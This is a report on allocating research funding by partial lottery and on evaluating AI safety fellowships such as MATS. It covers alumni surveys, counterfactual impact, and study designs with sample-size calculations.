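The Swiss National Science Foundation uses a more elaborate version, which Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025), in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, set out:

1. Statisticians estimate each application's quality from its scores, with an interval showing how uncertain the estimate is.
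2. They rank the applications and take the estimate for the last affordable one as a provisional funding line.
3. The foundation funds every application whose whole interval lies above the line and rejects every one whose whole interval lies below it.
4. It draws lots among the others for the remaining places.

For example, if there is money for 100 awards, 70 applications might be clearly above the line and 60 might be borderline. Those 60 would then enter a lottery for the remaining 30 awards.

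How much the lottery matters depends on how many applications enter it. New Zealand's Health Research Council has used the three-step procedure since 2013 for its Explorer Grants, worth NZ$150,000 each. *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu, Choy and colleagues, 2020) lists 394 applications up to 2019. Panels turned down 308 of them, and 56 of the remaining 86 won the draw, so reviewers still made most of the decisions. *Face-to-face panel meetings versus remote evaluation of fellowship applications* reports that Swiss fellowship panels used random selection for only eight of 134 applications.

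Lotteries can bring back the arbitrariness they are meant to remove. Under the three-step procedure, an applicant just below the threshold has no chance, while one just above it has the same chance as the best person in the pool. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026), in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, tested existing designs on real reviews and found that changing one review by one point could shift an applicant's chance by more than 30 percentage points. They propose making the chance rise steadily with the score:

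chance = w × score + b, with anything below 0 set to 0 and anything above 1 set to 1.

The funder chooses w, which sets how steeply applicants' chances rise with their score, and then picks b so that the chances add up to the number of places. In their example, four applicants compete for two places with w = 2 and b = −0.6. The strongest is certain to win, the one scoring 0.7 has an 80% chance, the one scoring 0.4 has a 20% chance, and the weakest has no chance.

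Any lottery may lower the quality of the applications selected. Goldberg and colleagues (2025) prove that a funder who knew exactly how review scores relate to quality could always do at least as well without one. Real funders don't know this, but their scores do contain some information about quality. Wang tested how much, using 10,625 papers rejected by a leading machine-learning conference. If the organisers had accepted 10% more papers, choosing the rejected papers with the highest average scores would have yielded papers ranked 6.6 percentile points higher for citations than choosing at random (interval 4.1 to 8.7).

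A real partial lottery would probably lose less, because it leaves out the weakest applications, whereas Wang's draw included every rejected paper. Citations also measure how well a paper did rather than how much an award would have helped its authors. A funder that wants to change researchers' careers may lose nothing by drawing lots among good applicants, since the top applicants it passes over often have other offers.

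The best-documented trial of partial randomisation is the British Academy's, which began in 2022 for grants of £10,000 in the humanities and social sciences. About 60% of applications pass the quality threshold and enter a random draw, according to the Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025). Applications rose from around 600 a round to over 1,100. The share of applications from researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 13% to 19%, and their share of awards from 11% to 17%.

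Most of that gain seems to come from who applied. The group's share of awards was about 85% of its share of applications before the change and about 89% afterwards, so the draw made little difference. Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change...*, compared the scheme with two Academy fellowships that kept ordinary review. They also found a rise of about 500 applicants a year, with a disproportionate increase among Asian and British Asian researchers.

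The Academy has extended the trial to 2028 partly because it is too early to know how winners' research turned out. The extra applicants also lower each person's chance of winning. If the number of awards stays the same, going from 600 applicants to 1,100 cuts that chance by almost half.

### The cost of applying

Acceptance rates in AI safety fellowships are already very low. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, according to *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, an online discussion. Pivotal, which runs a nine-week fellowship in London, said its rate was about 3.5% and that applying takes two to four hours.

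Pivotal's *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* offers a calculator for deciding whether it is worth the time. In simplified form,

expected gain = P × (stipend + other benefits − what you would earn otherwise) + value of the feedback − cost of your time.

In one example, an undergraduate has a 2% chance of winning an award. Winning would bring a stipend package worth £7,500 and other benefits they value at £8,000, but they would give up £3,000 of part-time earnings. Whether or not they win, they would get feedback worth £10 and spend four hours applying, which they value at £80. The expected gain is 0.02 × £12,500 + £10 − £80 = £180, so they should apply. They would break even at a chance of about 0.6%.

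An applicant who replied to Pivotal pointed out that chances are probably very uneven, with a few people likely to get in and most having almost no chance. Many applicants could therefore have less than a 0.6% chance without knowing it. The applicant also thought that rejections are demoralising and seldom come with useful feedback.

The calculator is right for one applicant but misleading for a field, because each person who gets a place takes it from someone else. At a 3.5% acceptance rate and three hours per application, applicants spend about 86 hours for every place awarded, nearly a quarter of the working time in a nine-week fellowship. Pivotal has since shortened its main form, which now takes under an hour, plus 15 to 30 minutes per mentor. MATS estimates one to two hours for its general application, which comes to 18 to 37 hours per place before any tests or interviews.

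Rejection may harm the field more than the hours spent on applications do. LawrenceC has met a few people who gave up on AI safety after a programme turned them down, and the near-miss NIH applicants in an earlier section left research more often than the winners. If 100 people apply for 3.5 places, and the fellowship raises each fellow's chance of joining the field by 25 points, it adds about 0.9 people. If one in 100 of those rejected gives up as a result, the field loses about as many people as it gained. Nobody has measured how often this happens, and many people persist. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 26% of the summer 2026 applicants had applied before, and that mentors ranked 15% of them, compared with 6% of first-timers.

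Holding the lottery before peer review can greatly reduce the time people spend on a competition. In 2024, a German foundation for university teaching received 5,792 eligible outlines of up to 1,500 characters, drew 500 at random, and asked those applicants for full proposals. After peer review it funded 152 of them, or 2.6% of those who entered. Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025), in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, estimate that the whole process cost 8.4% of the €50 million budget, mostly in applicants' time. They estimate that asking everyone for a full proposal would have cost 26.3%, but that figure comes from a simulation based on how many applicants said they would have submitted one. Applicants were split almost evenly on which system they preferred.

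The saving comes from asking applicants for less work before their odds improve, so a lottery held after peer review saves much less time. Three-quarters of the New Zealand applicants whom Liu and colleagues surveyed said the lottery hadn't changed how long they spent on their applications, typically ten days, because they still had to convince a panel first.

Fellowship funders with thousands of applicants may not want to reject most of them at random. They can still keep the first form to an hour, save work tests for people with a realistic chance, and tell rejected applicants how close they came. New Zealand's council tells people who passed the panel but lost the draw that their application was "fundable but not funded". *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (Times Higher Education, 2025) reports the British Academy's head as saying that rejected applicants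 had become more accepting of the result.

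## Judging what AI safety fellowships have achieved

AI safety covers technical work on making AI systems do what people intend and detecting when they don't, along with work on security, law and company policy. Weronika Żurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of the field's hiring needs, describes short fellowships as the default way for new researchers to enter the field.

The MATS fellowship ran for ten weeks in Berkeley and London in autumn 2026. MATS's *Autumn 2026* (2026) describes full-time work on a research project and at least an hour a week with a mentor, who may work at an AI company such as Anthropic or Google DeepMind. In its call for applications, MATS (2026) offered each fellow $5,000 a month, another $8,000 a month for computing, and housing, meals and travel. Fellows can then apply for a funded extension of six to 12 months, and about 80% of those who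 applied in recent cohorts got one. Other programmes are much shorter, such as ML4Good's eight-day residential bootcamps (ML4Good, 2026).

### Where alumni go

In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four cohorts, the last of which ran in summer 2023, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of these, 78% were working on *alignment*, the part of AI safety concerned with making AI systems pursue the goals people want. This included 49% who had a job or internship and 29% who were doing independent research. One respondent had found living on short-term grants too stressful to continue, so the 49% is a better guide to how many had a secure place in the field.

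A response rate of 46% implies about 157 alumni. The share of all alumni working on alignment would be 36% if none of the people who didn't reply worked on it, and 90% if all of them did. It is probably below the 78% found among respondents, because people who have left a field have less reason to answer a survey about it.

Another set of MATS figures suggests that the replies were unrepresentative. Only one of the 72 respondents worked on AI *capabilities* (making AI systems more powerful), which some people in AI safety consider harmful. MATS first reported 7%, then removed two people who hadn't finished the programme in the period and two who replied late. Including the late replies raises the share to 4% (three of 74). But MATS's later records of alumni careers show about eight people in safety jobs for every one in capabilities, so capabilities workers made up 11% of the two groups combined.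 Those records may cover more cohorts, which could explain some of the gap.

*MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports less encouraging results for people who had already won extra months of funding. Within five months of finishing, 61% were working full-time on AI safety, but only 6% were at a technical safety organisation and 17% had no job. Most had hoped to join a frontier lab, one of the companies that build the most advanced AI models, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who planned to do so and succeeded. These percentages are consistent with a group of 18 people, in which case the 6% is one person.

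MATS surveyed alumni again in 2025, received 123 replies and analysed 106 of them. Its table implies that 101 of the 106 worked at an AI safety organisation and 86 at a frontier lab. At least 81 people would have to be in both groups, which is hard to believe even if a company's safety team counts as both. The analysis's written summary puts the share at safety organisations at between 50% and a little over 80%. According to the analysis, successful alumni were also more likely to reply. A third of the 106 came from the cohort that had only just finished or was still running, so some may have listed the fellowship as their job. The survey is more useful on publications, and it found that about 64% had published something since MATS.

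MATS says in its recruitment notice for summer 2026 that about 80% of its alumni now work directly in AI safety or security and that around 10% have co-founded an AI safety start-up. The notice doesn't explain how MATS arrived at either number.

Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* is the widest count, covering 647 people from nine fellowships, including MATS. Clay found that 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other AI safety fellowship. Eighty had done one before and 72 did one after. The share who went on to another was 20% for ERA, a Cambridge programme, and 7% for MATS.

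Clay thinks it is inefficient that more than one in ten people need another fellowship. A commenter replied that some people may need six months of support to change career, not three. Either way, two programmes can count the same person's job as a success, so a funder who adds up the placements that different programmes report may count some people twice.

Clay's preliminary estimate is that about 80% of these people still work in AI safety. Clay made the estimate quickly, using AI tools to extract the data and judging by eye who worked in the field. The data include people who were still on a fellowship and leave out anyone who didn't mention theirs on LinkedIn. People who have left the field are probably less likely to mention it. Żurek doubts that the true share is much above 80% and sees several reasons why it might be lower, especially for short or remote programmes.

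Sam Holton and colleagues at the research firm Arb assessed AI Safety Camp, where small teams work on research projects. They tried to estimate the camp's effect instead of counting where participants ended up, and estimated that 5–10% of participants become AI safety researchers because of it. They gave the camp no credit for effects they couldn't measure, which lowers the estimate. They also warned that participants were already interested in AI safety, so some who seemed to make a big step into the field may not have needed the camp.

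The table puts the main claims side by side.

| Programme | Reported outcome | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| MATS, 2024 survey | 78% working on alignment | 72 replies, 46% of alumni |
| MATS extension, spring 2024 | 61% full-time on AI safety within five months | Possibly 18 people |
| MATS, 2026 recruitment notice | About 80% in AI safety or security | No method given |
| Nine fellowships together | About 80% in AI safety | Quick count from LinkedIn profiles |
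| LASR Labs | 90% went on to AI safety or security | No method given |
| Talos Fellowship | 70% placed | 58 of 83 alumni |
| BlueDot Impact | 25% in "impactful roles" within six months | No definition or number of graduates |
| Anthropic Fellows | Over 40% hired full-time | No method given |
| AI Safety Camp | 5–10% became researchers because of it | Outside assessment |

The Anthropic figure deserves little weight because it comes from a second-hand guide, Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Training Programs*. Anthropic may also be using the fellowship to assess job candidates, as some residency hosts do.

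The numbers in the table can't be used to rank the programmes. AI Safety Camp has the lowest number because it is the only programme that tries to subtract the people who would have joined the field anyway. A programme that places 80% of its alumni could also have an effect of 5–10%.

### The 2026 audit

In 2026 an evaluation specialist from outside the field audited 17 AI safety programmes, including MATS, BlueDot Impact, AI Safety Camp, the Anthropic Fellows and ARENA, which trains people in machine-learning engineering. The audit found that none of them had published a randomised trial or a comparison with rejected applicants or a matched group. Any that discussed what would have happened without the programme had only asked participants what they thought.

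Two programmes published the response rates for their surveys, two published caveats with their main figure, and one published its full cost per outcome. None had decided how to measure success before a cohort began. Some organisations reported different placement rates in different places.

This is a poor record for programmes that have received at least $70 million between them, though most are small, last under six months and have no evaluation staff. They already have much of the data they would need for an evaluation, since all of them score applicants and reject most of them. The next section covers how they could use that data.

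The audit also found that better-funded organisations tended to publish less. AI Safety Camp, which spends $60,000 to $300,000 a year, was the only one to commission an outside assessment and publish it in full. BlueDot Impact has raised $35 million and reports the 25% figure in the table. Kairos, which supports university groups and runs a remote mentoring programme, raised $50 million based on what it called a "shallow retrospective" of about 80 people.

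MATS's leaders replied that AI Safety Camp had commissioned its assessment because it was struggling to raise money, while organisations with willing funders had less reason to. That is probably true, but it means those organisations went without assessments partly because their funders didn't require them. The audit prompted ML4Good, which wasn't among the 17, to publish an impact assessment that includes its survey's response rate and its full cost per outcome. ML4Good plans to add a comparison group for its next cohort.

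### Did the programmes change people or just pick them?

The strongest evidence that MATS picks people who would have entered the field anyway is its own 2024 survey, in which 30% of respondents said they would have come without a stipend. Critics think people willing to do unpaid research for ten weeks or more are the kind who would have found a way into AI safety without MATS.

The 30% might have another explanation. People also give up pay for things they can't get elsewhere, and 72% of respondents described the mentorship as the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value. A student who would work unpaid with a particular researcher may have no other way to do so. The answer shows that the stipend made little difference to these people, but not whether the fellowship did. It may still help in setting the stipend.

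MATS's supporters rely mainly on what alumni say would have happened otherwise. In the alumni survey, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. MATS combined the two answers, so the figure doesn't show how many chose each. The bar for a publication was also low, since the most common kind was a post on the online forum LessWrong.

The testimony about new organisations is more specific. One respondent wrote that Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, "would counterfactually not exist without MATS". The founders of Cadenza Labs thought it probably wouldn't exist in any form without MATS. According to the answer about Timaeus, something like its research agenda would probably have appeared anyway, but MATS sped it up by more than a year.

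Apollo's founder, Marius Hobbhahn, gave a fuller account in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). He read about the risks of AI in 2015, studied machine learning to prepare for work on them, and began AI safety research on a personal grant in 2022. He was therefore already working in the field when he joined MATS, which gave him time to develop a research agenda and the chance to meet the people who became Apollo's first staff.

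Hobbhahn also credits the personal grant, encouragement from researchers in the San Francisco area and the donors who supplied Apollo's starting capital. Apollo may have needed all of these. If so, each funder could truthfully say that Apollo would not exist without its support, and adding up their claims would count Apollo more than once.

Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, argues that critics often have the wrong alternative to the program in mind. In an online comment, Kidd says that without MATS, a junior researcher would usually apply for a grant, move to a city with many AI safety researchers and hope to find a mentor. Kidd adds that many rejected applicants are very capable and still can't find anything better than MATS. If so, few rejected applicants find an equivalent. The substitution argument from the section on longer fellowships would then imply that MATS has a large effect on those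 it accepts. MATS could check Kidd's claim by finding out where rejected applicants went.

### What the main funder has published

In 2019, Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, made its first grant to what became MATS, then a student side project. The grant was for $250,000, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2025). The foundation's team for bringing people into work on catastrophic risks gave away over $150 million in 2025.

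*The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a member of that team, describes two surveys of people who were working on such risks or seemed likely to. The 2023 survey asked 329 people to name the four most important influences on their careers, without offering a list. Sixty per cent named at least one programme or organisation the team was funding.

| Influence | Respondents who named it |
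|---|---|
| University groups | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity | 20% |
| EAG and EAGx conferences | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 11% |
| MATS | 2% |

The funder ran the survey itself, which may have reminded people of the programmes it pays for, and it found some respondents through those programmes. The essay acknowledges both problems. The survey also covered only people who had joined the field or were close to it. A university group that 82 people named may have reached thousands of students who went on to do something else.

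The 2% who named MATS were only six people, but MATS was new and had few alumni at the time. The more common answers are more useful. Most were things people come across before they apply for a research fellowship, so many future fellows had probably decided to work on AI risk by then. Adam Kaufman, who works at Redwood Research, credits a Harvard student group with making AI safety a serious option for him, and an internship at Redwood with leading to his job. If that order is typical, student groups recruit people to the field and fellowships help them find work in it.

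The EAGx organisers argue that an event can redirect a few attendees without changing the average that Fodor and Tidmarsh measured. The conferences' 12% fits that argument, because Coefficient Giving's survey would mostly reach the attendees who were redirected.

Coefficient Giving's *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026) reports on $13 million of grants to 28 careers organisations, most of them working outside AI safety. Using a model, the foundation estimates about $5,500 of social benefit for every dollar spent, but describes this figure as early and uncertain. It also noticed that applicants tracked their results very differently, and is considering a project to set common standards. MATS's leaders say that Coefficient Giving has also done several detailed studies of MATS's impact, but it has never published them.

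### Getting people there sooner

MATS's leaders say their main aim is to pick the strongest applicants and get them into AI safety work as fast as possible, rather than to add people who would otherwise have stayed out of the field. They also say the best people would have taken a better offer if they had one. This is a fair reason to think the fellowship was their best option at the time, but it doesn't show how much better it was than their next option.

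How much acceleration is worth depends on how long the work will matter:

researcher-years gained = (people who would never have joined × years they stay) + (people who join sooner × time saved).

Suppose that, of 100 fellows, ten would never have joined the field without the programme and 60 start six months sooner because of it. If the ten new people each stay for ten years, they add 100 researcher-years, and the earlier starts add 30. Now suppose only the next two years count, because AI systems will be doing most of the research after that. The new people add 20 researcher-years and the earlier starts still add 30.

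Many people who run AI safety programmes expect very powerful AI within a few years, so it is reasonable for them to value speed. But short timelines also weaken the case for training juniors. One commenter on the capacity-building essay guessed that half of the people starting on AI safety in the next year might never catch up with AI systems at research. Another asked whether short timelines should count against this kind of work, and the essay's author replied that newcomers, including some university students, often do useful work within a year.

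There is little evidence on how much time programmes save. In the 2024 survey, 10% of alumni reported that MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months. These are alumni's own guesses about papers and posts, and nobody has published a comparison of how quickly fellows and similar applicants found their first job in the field. Julian Hazell, who has worked on AI policy at Coefficient Giving, did a fellowship at GovAI, an AI governance institute, and received a Coefficient Giving grant. Hazell thinks a move into AI governance was likely anyway, but that the fellowship and grant made it much faster.

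Fellowships can also slow people down. One MATS alumnus thought that staying in a machine-learning job would have made them a better engineer, and another thought that MATS had taken time away from learning to code. The extension can add up to a year before someone starts a permanent job, which sets them back if an employer would have hired them straight away.

### Who would have had the job otherwise?

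A fellowship adds someone to the AI safety field only if they wouldn't have got a job there without it and their employer wouldn't otherwise have hired someone equally good. Suppose 80 of 100 alumni have jobs in the field, and 30 of them wouldn't have found one without the fellowship. If employers could have filled 20 of those 30 jobs just as well from the other applicants, the programme has added ten people. None of the 17 audited programmes has published evidence on whether employers had equally good alternatives, and a survey of fellows couldn't provide it.

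This is a problem for Kidd's argument. If many rejected applicants are excellent and have nowhere better to go, the fellowship may do a lot for the people who get in. But those rejected applicants could also have filled the jobs that fellows went on to get, which makes the fellowship's effect on the field smaller.

A fellowship's effect on the field depends partly on what its alumni gain. In MATS's 2025 survey, 32 people credited the programme with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with a stronger CV and 21 with a reference from their mentor. Better skills make the field more productive whoever gets the job, while a stronger CV mainly helps one applicant beat another.

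A fellowship on a CV can still help employers. Small organisations with no recruiting staff can use a place on a competitive fellowship as a first filter, and a mentor who has watched someone work for ten weeks can tell them more than an interview would. So a programme might be useful even if it didn't change how many people ended up in the field. But a funder who mainly wanted this benefit could get part of it for much less money. Żurek suggests that programmes share details of strong candidates they had no room for, and let those candidates skip the early stages of applying elsewhere.

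Founders are the clearest exception to displacement, because a new organisation creates jobs instead of filling existing ones. The 10% of MATS alumni who have reportedly co-founded one may therefore matter more than the 80% who work in the field. But founders still compete for donors' money. If Apollo's donors would otherwise have backed another good team, some of Apollo's jobs replaced jobs that team would have created.

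### More graduates, too few people to supervise them

Żurek estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026. If 80% of them were to work in the field, it would need about 1,600 to 2,000 places for them that year. The number of places needed is actually lower, since some fellows will return to a degree or do another fellowship. There seems to be no public count of vacancies to compare it with, but this is a very large intake for what Żurek calls a young and small field.

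Many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants, yet Żurek notes that many also leave places unfilled. Żurek thinks a few governance fellowships might do so because they struggle to find applicants who meet the basic requirements. If so, an organisation could see either a shortage of good juniors or a surplus of juniors, depending on how high it sets its bar.

Senior researchers who can supervise newcomers are scarcer than the newcomers. MATS staff interviewed hiring managers, research leads and funders about this and, by Żurek's account, concluded that organisations with too few experienced researchers become extremely selective and look for people who can work with little supervision. Recent progress in AI is pushing demand further towards senior people, and Żurek expects the need for juniors to keep falling. MATS describes the interviews as a synthesis of impressions, not a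 quantitative study.

Mentoring during a fellowship takes fairly little senior staff time. If 120 fellows each see a mentor for one to three hours a week over ten weeks, that takes 1,200 to 3,600 hours, or between about eight months and two years of one person's full-time work. Supervising fellows after they are hired takes more. If 100 of them get jobs and each needs two hours of supervision a week, that takes over 9,000 hours a year until they can work alone. A programme can therefore look easy to expand while the organisations that would hire its alumni have no capacity to supervise more people.

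Plenty of people seem willing to mentor, since MATS accepted only 27% of mentor applicants for its winter 2026 programme. But its leaders say strong mentors are much rarer than strong fellows. Some of the rejected applicants might make good research managers, a job that is hard to fill and that, Żurek argues, doesn't require being a great researcher.

Other unfilled jobs are outside research. Żurek reports shortages of senior operations staff, grantmakers and people who run programmes. General openings can attract hundreds of applicants but almost nobody the organisation wants to hire, often because few are both experienced and familiar with AI safety. Research fellowships do little to fix this because they mostly reject people without research skills. MATS added a track for founders and field-builders in autumn 2026, which may help.

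Experienced people from other industries are an obvious source of candidates, but they also struggle to join the field. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 professionals who were seriously trying to do so, and seven with organisation leaders and recruiters. Żurek thinks new programmes could still do a lot of good if they trained more senior people or people for jobs that are hard to fill. The displacement argument is also weaker for these programmes, because some of those jobs might otherwise have stayed empty.

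## Evaluating a programme and working out its cost per added researcher

The 17 programmes in the 2026 audit already hold the scores and contact details of rejected applicants, so each could compare its fellows with them. The evaluation specialist who did the audit has proposed a cheap way to do this. Much of the work is preventing the people who run a programme from influencing the result, even by accident.

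### From application form to published result

The evaluator first decides what counts as success and when to check for it, and publishes both decisions before anyone looks at the data. The auditor suggests full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision, with publications as a second outcome. For a ten-week fellowship, that is about a year after the programme ends. MATS staff discussing the *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem* thought it hard to judge a fellow's career until 3 to 12 months after the programme, so 18 months from the decision should be late enough. Anyone can check both outcomes using public profiles and conference proceedings.

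An evaluation needs a written definition of "full-time work on AI safety" that a stranger could apply. The definition should specify whether to count a PhD student with a safety thesis, a researcher living on a three-month grant, or an engineer on the safety team of a company that builds frontier models. Fellows who go on to another fellowship need their own category, because if they counted as successes, programmes could raise their figures by passing fellows to one another.

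An evaluator who checks only once, at 18 months, can't distinguish a researcher the programme added from one who would have entered the field at month 24 anyway. Recording the month each person started their first job in the field can also show how much time the programme saved. A commenter with a background in global health recommended following people for three to five years, which would show whether those outside the programme catch up.

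The programme has to keep the original application scores, including each reviewer's marks, the final ranking and any exceptions. A combined score can hide disagreement between reviewers, but if two people scored the same application, an evaluator can use their separate marks to check how far apart they were. One hiring manager who commented on the audit described a recruitment round that failed because the panellists had different ideas of a strong candidate and nobody noticed until afterwards.

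Applicants gave their details only to apply for a place. The auditor recommends either asking past applicants for fresh consent or writing a formal assessment of the programme's legitimate interest in using their data. The analysis should replace names with codes and report nothing about individuals. Asking for consent after the decision could bias the comparison, because rejected applicants have less reason to agree. A consent tick box on the application form avoids this for future cohorts. Kairos is building a consent-based database of applicants and participants, which could serve several programmes.

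The evaluator then follows the near-miss applicants and everyone who received an offer, including those who declined it. Leaving out people who declined may have biased the Dutch Rubicon study.

Finding the same share of people in both groups matters just as much. Suppose a programme made 100 offers and has 100 near-miss applicants. The evaluator finds 90 of the people who received offers, 72 of them in the field, and 70 of the near-miss applicants, 42 of them in the field. Among the people found, the shares in the field are 80% and 60%, a gap of 20 points. If all the missing near-miss applicants are in the field and none of the missing people with offers are, the gap is zero. If the reverse is true, it is 40 points. The true gap is probably nearer the middle of that range, but readers can judge this only if the report gives the share found in each group.

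Whoever decides which jobs count should not know who got into the programme. People list fellowships on their profiles, so one person can delete those entries before a colleague classifies the jobs.

One commenter distrusted the approach because a programme could run the analysis privately and share its data only if the result was good. Publishing the plan first helps but doesn't prevent this. It is safer to give an outside evaluator the scores before anyone has looked up what happened to the applicants, under an agreement to publish whatever the result.

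### Three ways to compare

A *retrospective near-miss comparison* is the quickest design. The evaluator counts how many fellows and how many near-miss applicants from past cohorts are in the field, then subtracts the second number from the first. Anyone who received a decision by the end of 2024 has passed the 18-month mark.

MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* shows who could be in such a comparison for summer 2026. Of 2,203 applicants, 804 reached the last stage, where mentors ranked 189. MATS made offers to 126 of those and put the other 63 on a waiting list. A further 330 reached a work test or an interview without being ranked. Including these 330 would make the comparison more precise but less fair, because mentors had already passed them over.

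The gap between fellows and waitlisted applicants partly reflects selection, because mentors preferred the fellows. It may also understate the fellowship's effect, because some waitlisted people will have joined another programme's fellowship. These errors push in opposite directions, but nobody knows their sizes, so they may not cancel.

*Regression discontinuity* deals with the selection effect better, but each programme has too few applicants near its cutoff. The audit therefore proposes pooling several programmes by converting each applicant's score into a distance from their programme's cutoff. The result is an average across programmes, so it can't show which one works best.

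Someone who has rated applicants for the bootcamp organiser ML4Good objected that the line isn't always arbitrary, because a bootcamp may admit everyone above a fixed standard, whether that is 15 people or 25. But the method doesn't need an arbitrary line, only similar people just above and just below it, and the same commenter expected little difference between the 15th and 16th candidates.

MATS is harder to evaluate. Its central score helps decide who reaches the last stage, but mentors then choose the fellows, so crossing the scoring line probably changes a person's chance of a place only slightly. If it raised that chance by ten percentage points, the study would need 100 times the sample of one where the line alone decided who got a place. The central review also began only in summer 2026. For earlier cohorts, an evaluator could treat each mentor's selection as a small competition,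 as Non and colleagues did with the Rubicon rankings. But with 189 ranked people and about 100 mentors, most of these competitions would have only a few entrants.

A *lottery among closely ranked applicants* gives the clearest estimate of a programme's effect. In summer 2026, MATS could have offered places to its 66 strongest applicants and drawn lots for the other 60 places among the remaining 123 people whom mentors had ranked. The result would apply to applicants near the cutoff. To respect mentors' preferences, MATS could have drawn lots within pairs whom a mentor rated about equally, much as CeMENT drew lots within research fields.

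### How many people an evaluation needs

The usual formula for comparing two groups of equal size gives the number of people in each as

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares in the field with and without the programme. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

The formula gives 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.25) / 0.01, or about 385 people per group, to tell 60% from 50%. Telling 70% from 50% takes about 90 per group, roughly a quarter as many, because the difference is twice as large.

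AI safety cohorts range from about 12 to 120 people. The next table instead shows the smallest improvement a study could reliably detect, assuming that half of the comparison group is in the field and the two groups are the same size.

| People per group | Smallest rise with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 12 | 50% to 94% |
| 30 | 50% to 82% |
| 60 | 50% to 74% |
| 120 | 50% to 68% |
| 385 | 50% to 60% |

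The formula is only approximate for groups as small as 12, but evaluators still can't learn much from one cohort of a programme that size. For comparison, CeMENT's estimated effect on staying in academia was 11 percentage points.

Regression discontinuity needs far more people. David McKenzie sets out the reason in the World Bank's *Power Calculations for Regression Discontinuity Evaluations*. The sample has to grow by a factor of

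1 / (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between an applicant's score and getting the award. In a lottery it is zero and the factor is one. In regression discontinuity the score decides who gets the award, so the two are hard to separate. The factor is 2.75 if scores follow a bell curve centred on the line and four if they are spread evenly around it.

Both figures assume that success rises with score in a straight line, so the evaluator can use every applicant. Evaluators usually discard people far from the cutoff, which is the main reason *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education* arrived at a factor of 9 to 17. Exceptions to the cutoff increase the required sample further. If crossing the cutoff raises the chance of a place by only 60 percentage points, the sample must grow by another factor of 1/0.6², or 2.8. In McKenzie's worked example, a trial with 264 people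 has the same power as a regression discontinuity with 6,568.

| Design | Total people to detect 50% to 60% | Total people to detect 50% to 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Near-miss comparison | 770 | 180 |
| Lottery | 770 | 180 |
| Regression discontinuity | 2,100 to 13,100 | 500 to 3,100 |

The near-miss comparison needs no more people than the lottery, but a selection effect biases its estimate. A larger sample makes that estimate more precise without removing the bias.

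Żurek estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish in 2026. If every programme pooled its data and included an equal number of near-miss applicants, the field would supply 4,000 to 5,000 people a year. That is enough to detect a 20-point effect, but enough to detect a ten-point effect only if the factor is below about six. The number of different people would be smaller, because many apply to several programmes, and a near-miss applicant at one may be a fellow at another.

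Evaluators can calculate the sample size they need with software from Cattaneo, Titiunik and Vazquez-Bare (2019), *Power calculations for regression-discontinuity designs*, instead of relying on factors that come from schools. The current version of the software, the free *rdpower* package, can also work out the smallest effect that a given study could detect. A programme could run it on its past scores before deciding whether a study is worth doing.

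For MATS, the lottery described above would put about 60 winners and 63 losers from each cohort into the study. MATS has moved to three cohorts a year. If they are all of similar size, two cohorts would be enough to detect a rise from 50% to 70%, and results would be ready about two years after the first draw. Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% would take seven cohorts and about three and a half years.

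### Ryan Kidd's objections

Kidd, who helps run MATS, replied to these proposals in the discussion of the audit. Kidd expects artificial general intelligence within a few years and thinks every cohort matters, so taking even slightly weaker fellows could do lasting harm by wasting the best mentors' time. Those mentors are volunteers who want to work only with the strongest people, and MATS can't make them accept anyone else. Kidd also thinks the answer would come late, because the most valuable results, such as new organisations and leading jobs, typically appear six to 18 months after the fellowship.

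These are good arguments against randomising the whole intake. As the auditor pointed out, they are much weaker against studying past cohorts, which doesn't require drawing lots or persuading a mentor to take a stranger. It also requires no further waiting for results. Even for a lottery, the speed objection is weaker than it looks. If Kidd's "few years" means three, MATS will run about nine more cohorts, and a result after two years would come in time for the last three.

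Mentors are the more serious obstacle to a trial. Strong mentors are scarce, and losing one could do more harm than the trial would do good. A commenter replied that if applicants near the line differ little, a programme loses little by choosing between them at random. How much it loses depends on how well mentors can tell these applicants apart, and the evidence on panels suggests they often can't. Mentors might still object, and MATS could find out by asking them. It could run a trial with only those who agreed, but the trial would then measure the effect only for their fellows.

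Kidd also doubted that the result would change much, believing that most of the alternatives a donor might fund already have plenty of money. The commenter thought the details would matter more than the overall result. For example, a trial might find that a fellowship helps people into jobs but not into better ones, or that it steers them away from work on AI capabilities. MATS could use either finding to change the programme.

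Some commenters worried about fairness, since the best applicant could lose a draw. Others thought a lottery would be fair if the organisers explained it in advance. One suggested giving losers a certificate stating that they had been good enough to get in. This would be kind, but it would also give them some of the fellowship's CV value, so the trial would mainly measure the effect of the mentoring and the money.

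Kidd offered two quicker alternatives. Experts could judge the research that fellows produce by the end of the programme, or someone could build a database of everyone in AI safety and trace how they got there. Expert judgements would help MATS compare its own fellows with each other, but not with rejected applicants, who have no end-of-programme research to judge. The database is more promising if it includes people who applied but never entered the field.

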